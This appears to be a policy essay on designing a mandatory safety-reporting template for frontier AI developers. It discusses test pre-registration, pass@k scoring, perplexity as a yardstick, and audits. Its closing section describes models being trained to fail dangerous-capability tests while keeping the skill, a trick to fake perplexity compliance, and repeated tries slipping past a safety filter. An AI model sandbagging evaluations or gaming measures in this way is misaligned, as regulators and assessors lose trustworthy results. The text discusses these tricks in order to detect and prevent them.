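No regulator has tried two safety templates on AI developers and compared the results, so anyone designing one has to borrow evidence from other fields, and not all of it will transfer. More than 6,000 facilities reported greenhouse gases in the first year of the US program, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. The models also change quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. AI safety also has no standard units like the grams on a food label, so nobody can directly compare a score of 40% on one developer's hacking test with 40% on another's.

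Improving internal testing is a narrower goal than informing the public. A template achieves it only if it requires developers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, or to run their existing tests better.

### Blanks, methods and dates

The template should let a developer skip a test only if it enters "not tested", a reason, and the name of the person who accepted that reason. A company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test, so skipping a test has to carry some disadvantage. The reason should be one that somebody can check, such as "a lighter test on 5 May found no relevant ability". The bare "N.A." that Dhar and colleagues had to enter for one model's safety tests wouldn't be enough. The case for this rule rests mostly on theory, and the same theory predicts that the developers with the most worrying models will skip tests despite the disadvantage.

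The template should also specify how developers measure what they report. The US toxics inventory accepts estimates, while the greenhouse gas program prescribed methods and almost certainly produced new measurement. That finding applies only partly to AI. Burning a given amount of fuel releases about the same carbon dioxide in any boiler, so regulators could set one formula and keep it, but a test of an AI model may be useless within a year. Regulators can set longer-lasting minimum conditions, such as ten attempts at each task with the model's safeguards switched off, and a list of facts that the developer must give about any test it runs.

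Developers should register important tests before running them, along with the result that would change their plans. Part of this is already normal practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. In medicine, a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the significance threshold appeared among trials registered late but not among those registered on time.

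Outsiders can tell when a clinical trial began because it takes months or years and has a first patient, but an AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, look at the score, and then register the test as if it had not yet run it. Registration would work better if the deadline came before the model finished training. The developer could still test unfinished versions, so someone with access to its computer logs would need to check for earlier tests. Developers should still be allowed to run unregistered tests if they label them as such, because a ban would discourage staff from following up surprising results.

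Reuel and colleagues left commitments made before a test out of their reporting system and pointed to separate registries for them, because they worried that evaluators wouldn't adopt a system with fields for things that leave no published trace. That is a good reason when the format is voluntary. A mandatory template could include a date and a link to the registry entry, which would take a minute to fill in.

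A public edit history should transfer well from medicine to AI because it depends on how a website stores its entries and hardly at all on the subject. In the study of German trials, 14% had changes to a primary outcome that were visible only in the history. The problem in medicine is that few people read these histories, but there are so few frontier AI developers that one researcher could read every change. Dhar and colleagues' proposal would also let readers act on what they find, through a published procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and deadlines for a response.

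### One entry in full

Suppose a developer tests its model on 40 hacking tasks, and the model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one try. With one try per task, it should solve about 2 of the 40. With ten independent tries, the chance that it solves a given task at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so it should solve about 16.

If the template has a single free field, the entry might be:

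> **Score:** 5%

Another developer with an identical model could enter 40%, and both entries would be true. A reader can't convert one number into the other, because a different model might always solve the same two tasks and never solve the rest.

| | Solves every task 5% of the time | Always solves 2 tasks, never the other 38 |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 5% | 5% |
| Right at least once in ten tries | 40% | 5% |
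| Right on all ten tries | About 0% | 5% |

Researchers call the second row pass@k and the third pass^k, where k is the number of tries. If the chance of success is p on every try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, uses both because a single-try score doesn't separate whether a system can reach the right answer from whether it does so consistently.

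Which row matters depends on the danger. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked and try again, so the second row applies. A novice who gets ten different answers about a laboratory procedure, and can't tell which is right, gains less from having one good answer among them. Repeated tries also make safeguards easier to get past. A filter that misses 5% of harmful requests will let at least one through in ten independent tries about 40% of the time.

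With fixed fields, the first model's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Final version, safeguards off |
| Task selection | 50 written, 10 dropped because an earlier model always solved them |
| Attempts | 10 per task, 400 in total |
| Solved on the first try | 2 of 40 (5%), 95% interval 1% to 17% |
| Solved at least once | 16 of 40 (40%), 95% interval 25% to 57% |
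| Solved every time | 0 of 40 |
| Elicitation | Code tools and web access; three staff spent two weeks on prompts; no extra training |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards if the upper end of the "at least once" interval reaches 50%; registered 3 March, before training ended |
| Decision | Threshold reached; release delayed until the new safeguards pass their own test |
| Outside check | Evaluator reran 10 tasks of its own choosing |

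The developer could fill in the free field with whatever number it already had, but completing the fixed fields requires new measurement because it has to run the test ten times.

The task selection field can change the conclusion by itself. Developers often drop tasks that models already solve because those tasks no longer show progress, but a hacker could still use the abilities they test. If the new model also solves the ten dropped tasks, its result is 26 of 50, or 52%, and even the plain percentage is over the threshold.

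The intervals treat the 40 tasks as a sample of the many similar tasks a hacker might attempt, and they are wide because the sample is small. With a single try per task, this model has a 13% chance of solving none (0.95⁴⁰), and its developer could then honestly report 0%. Publishing a range is practical, since Epoch AI already does it for its capability index, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 with bounds of about 152 and 158.

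Applying the threshold to the upper end of the interval also gives the developer a reason to test more. If it wrote 160 tasks and the model again solved 40% of them, the interval would shrink to about 32% to 48%, which is below the threshold. Applying the threshold to the plain percentage would not reward further testing, and a developer that got a low score by luck on a small test would do best to stop there. The developer could abuse the upper-end rule by adding near-copies of tasks the model fails, so the evaluator needs to see the tasks.

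Elicitation matters because small gains add up over repeated tries. If better prompts raised the chance of success from 5% to 10% per try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would rise from 40% to 65%. A reader who knows that three people spent two weeks on prompts can judge whether a determined hacker might do better.

#### A real test with the same problem

A model's score can depend heavily on how correct answers are counted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

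Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. But the stricter measure also separates models that look almost identical on the usual one. The top five models scored within two points of each other on a single try, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most generous measure and the strictest ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

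The paper also shows why a template needs a field for task selection. Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found such a failure absurd. The models would probably do better on easy questions chosen without this rule. Readers can allow for this because the paper states the rule. It also breaks down the errors by type, showing that 73% involved visual perception, which a single total would have hidden.

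*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't measure danger, so its numbers don't belong in a safety report. But safety tests have the same counting problem, because developers have to choose how many tries to use for almost any test.

### What managers saw and what stays inside

None of these fields shows whether anyone used the result. To find out, a regulator needs the memo, slides or other document given to the people who approved the model. Even comparing dates would help. If managers approved the release on Monday and the test results arrived on Thursday, the results didn't affect the decision.

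The precedent is the management approach in US segment reporting, which made analysts' forecasts more accurate but gave companies a reason to show their executives less. That incentive may be stronger for AI safety, because a chief executive needs detailed profit figures to run the company but can launch a model without a detailed safety memo. The developer should therefore submit the document in addition to the standard fields, which it would have to complete whatever its managers saw. The document should go to the regulator or an outside assessor rather than be published, because staff will start writing it for the public if the public can read it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for audits, with full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary for everyone else.

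The template must also cover models that a developer uses but doesn't release. Power companies shifted output to plants that didn't have to report, and an AI developer could similarly keep a capable model unreleased while its staff use it for research. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without being deployed outside the company. The duty to report should therefore begin with the first substantial internal use. There is no documented case of a developer holding a model back to avoid a form, and developers have commercial reasons to keep some models to themselves. But a rule that begins at release would miss those models whatever the motive.

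A model can also fall outside a disclosure rule without its developer trying to avoid the rule. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover an equally capable model that a developer learns to train with fewer. A template that covers every model a large developer trains or uses, with a short entry for the weak ones, would prevent this.

Finally, someone has to check the entries. The checker needs access inside the company because an unreleased model with its safeguards off, unlike packaged food, can't be bought and sent to a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have given assessors such access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria, instead of only validating the ones a company picked. They also want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor.

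The checker should give entries marked "not tested" at least as much attention as completed ones. Otherwise it will overlook missing tests, just as the US trial registry's reviewers overlook missing results because they check only what researchers submit.

### The search for a common yardstick

Good evidence supports publishing in a comparable form. Factories that ranked badly on the first published emissions figures later made larger cuts, and California's supply-chain law had more effect where it did more to make reports comparable. A cement plant can divide its emissions by tons of cement, but AI developers have no equivalent denominator, and in late 2026 two leading developers argued publicly about a candidate for one.

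OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures, despite the help this gives competitors. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

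A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.25 and 0.04 has a perplexity of 0.01^(−1/2), or 10. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

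Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

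Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed all their effort into the later stages of training.

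Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they depend on the test data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one splits it into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 10. If the other splits it into 80, its perplexity is 10^(100/80), or about 18, although both predict the passage equally well. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would remove this difference, but not differences caused by the test data. Mowshowitz would be content at first to follow each company's scores over time.

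A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so the probability of the whole text is zero and the perplexity is infinite. The model would comply with any limit but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch that trick but worry about subtler ones, and about honest changes in training methods that make it less clear what counts as cheating. They would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

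Most of these objections are to using perplexity as a limit, and they apply much less to reporting it in a template. A developer gains little by faking a bad score if nothing depends on it, and both companies have now published their curves voluntarily. An outside body could run the test on a shared set of hidden texts, which Larsen and colleagues think would be fairly easy to assemble. The scores would help show how fast models are improving.

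Requiring developers to report loss would do little to improve internal testing, because they already calculate it for their own research. Larsen and colleagues list Pachocki's caveats about the measure, including that it is far removed from evaluations anyone can act on. Loss can't show whether a model helps a novice make a weapon or how often a safeguard fails, so developers still have to test for those separately.

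### A fixed core and a revisable annex

Any template that names particular tests will become outdated. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, when researchers published it in 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting the scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be a sign of cheating. If a law had required every developer to report MMLU scores, developers would now be reporting uninformative results.

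The fields in the worked entry would stay relevant longer, because the number of attempts and how a developer selected its tasks will matter for almost any test. This suggests dividing the template in two.

| | Fixed core | Revisable annex |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Version tested, attempts, task selection, uncertainty, elicitation, threshold, decision, outside check, reasons for not testing | Risks to test, reference tests, minimum elicitation, shared yardsticks |
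| Who changes it | Legislature, or a regulator after full consultation | Regulator with outside specialists, perhaps twice a year |
| Comparison over time | Across many years | Mainly within one edition |
| Main weakness | Too general to ensure a good test | Companies may influence revisions |

The core of the template should be short. Reuel and colleagues found that, for the median benchmark, 10.7% of the information in their framework was publicly available. That result comes from a voluntary system, so it doesn't show what developers would do under a legal duty, but a long form full of blanks would make the important ones hard to spot. The core also needs stable numbering, which bank supervisors already require in their fixed templates.

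When a test in the annex stops being useful, developers could report the old and new tests together for one round so readers can connect the two series. Individual entries should also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. For example, results from testing a model without web access would lapse the day the developer gave the model web access.

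Food labels needed much less revision than a frontier AI template would. The US nutrition label went more than twenty years without a major revision, and the quantities it reported, such as grams of fat, kept the same meaning throughout. Banking rules change more often, but frequent revision is expensive because thousands of banks and their auditors have to learn each new version. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could discuss a draft with all of them in a week. Having so few companies also makes it easy for them to dominate the discussion, since they employ many of the people who understand the tests.

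### Gaming, misuse, cost and avoidance

Developers will probably train toward the listed tests, much as Chilean food companies brought their products to just below the warning thresholds. Keeping most of the questions secret helps. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs, so a developer can see what the test is like without being able to memorize it. On tests of dangerous abilities, however, a developer benefits from a low score. It could teach a model to fail the listed tasks while keeping the underlying skill, or put little effort into eliciting that skill. Hidden questions offer less protection against this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train the model further to bring out abilities a company has obscured, and the same check would work for a hacking test.

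Detailed reports could help malicious users. The elicitation field is the hardest case, because a full account of how testers got the best performance out of a model is close to a set of instructions for misusing it. The number of attempts, the sample size and the staff time reveal much less, so developers could publish those and give the prompts and tasks only to the regulator and the assessor. The public then couldn't check the part that often matters most, so the assessor should at least confirm publicly that the private account exists and matches the summary.

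A template might heavily burden small developers for little benefit, as many small banks say the loan-loss rule did to them. Dhar and colleagues argue that reports should be easy to write and shouldn't require tests that use too much computing power. Reuel and colleagues collect information from existing records, because separate forms duplicate work and evaluators haven't widely adopted them. Testing software could record the attempts, settings and intervals automatically, as the model-building tools on Hugging Face did with carbon emissions.

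The tests are still expensive, and ten tries cost about ten times as much as one. A small developer could start with a light test and have to run the full version only if the light one found something. An exemption based on revenue alone would be simpler, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

The hardest case is a developer that suspects a test would produce a bad result and would rather accept the penalty for a blank field than run it. Fixed testing dates would keep the developer from waiting for a convenient moment, and letting the assessor choose the test would keep it from picking a superficial one. Lawmakers could also penalize a missing test more heavily than a bad result that the developer reports and acts on. Customers and courts might still punish the bad result, so the assessor would need to see the computer logs as well as the form.
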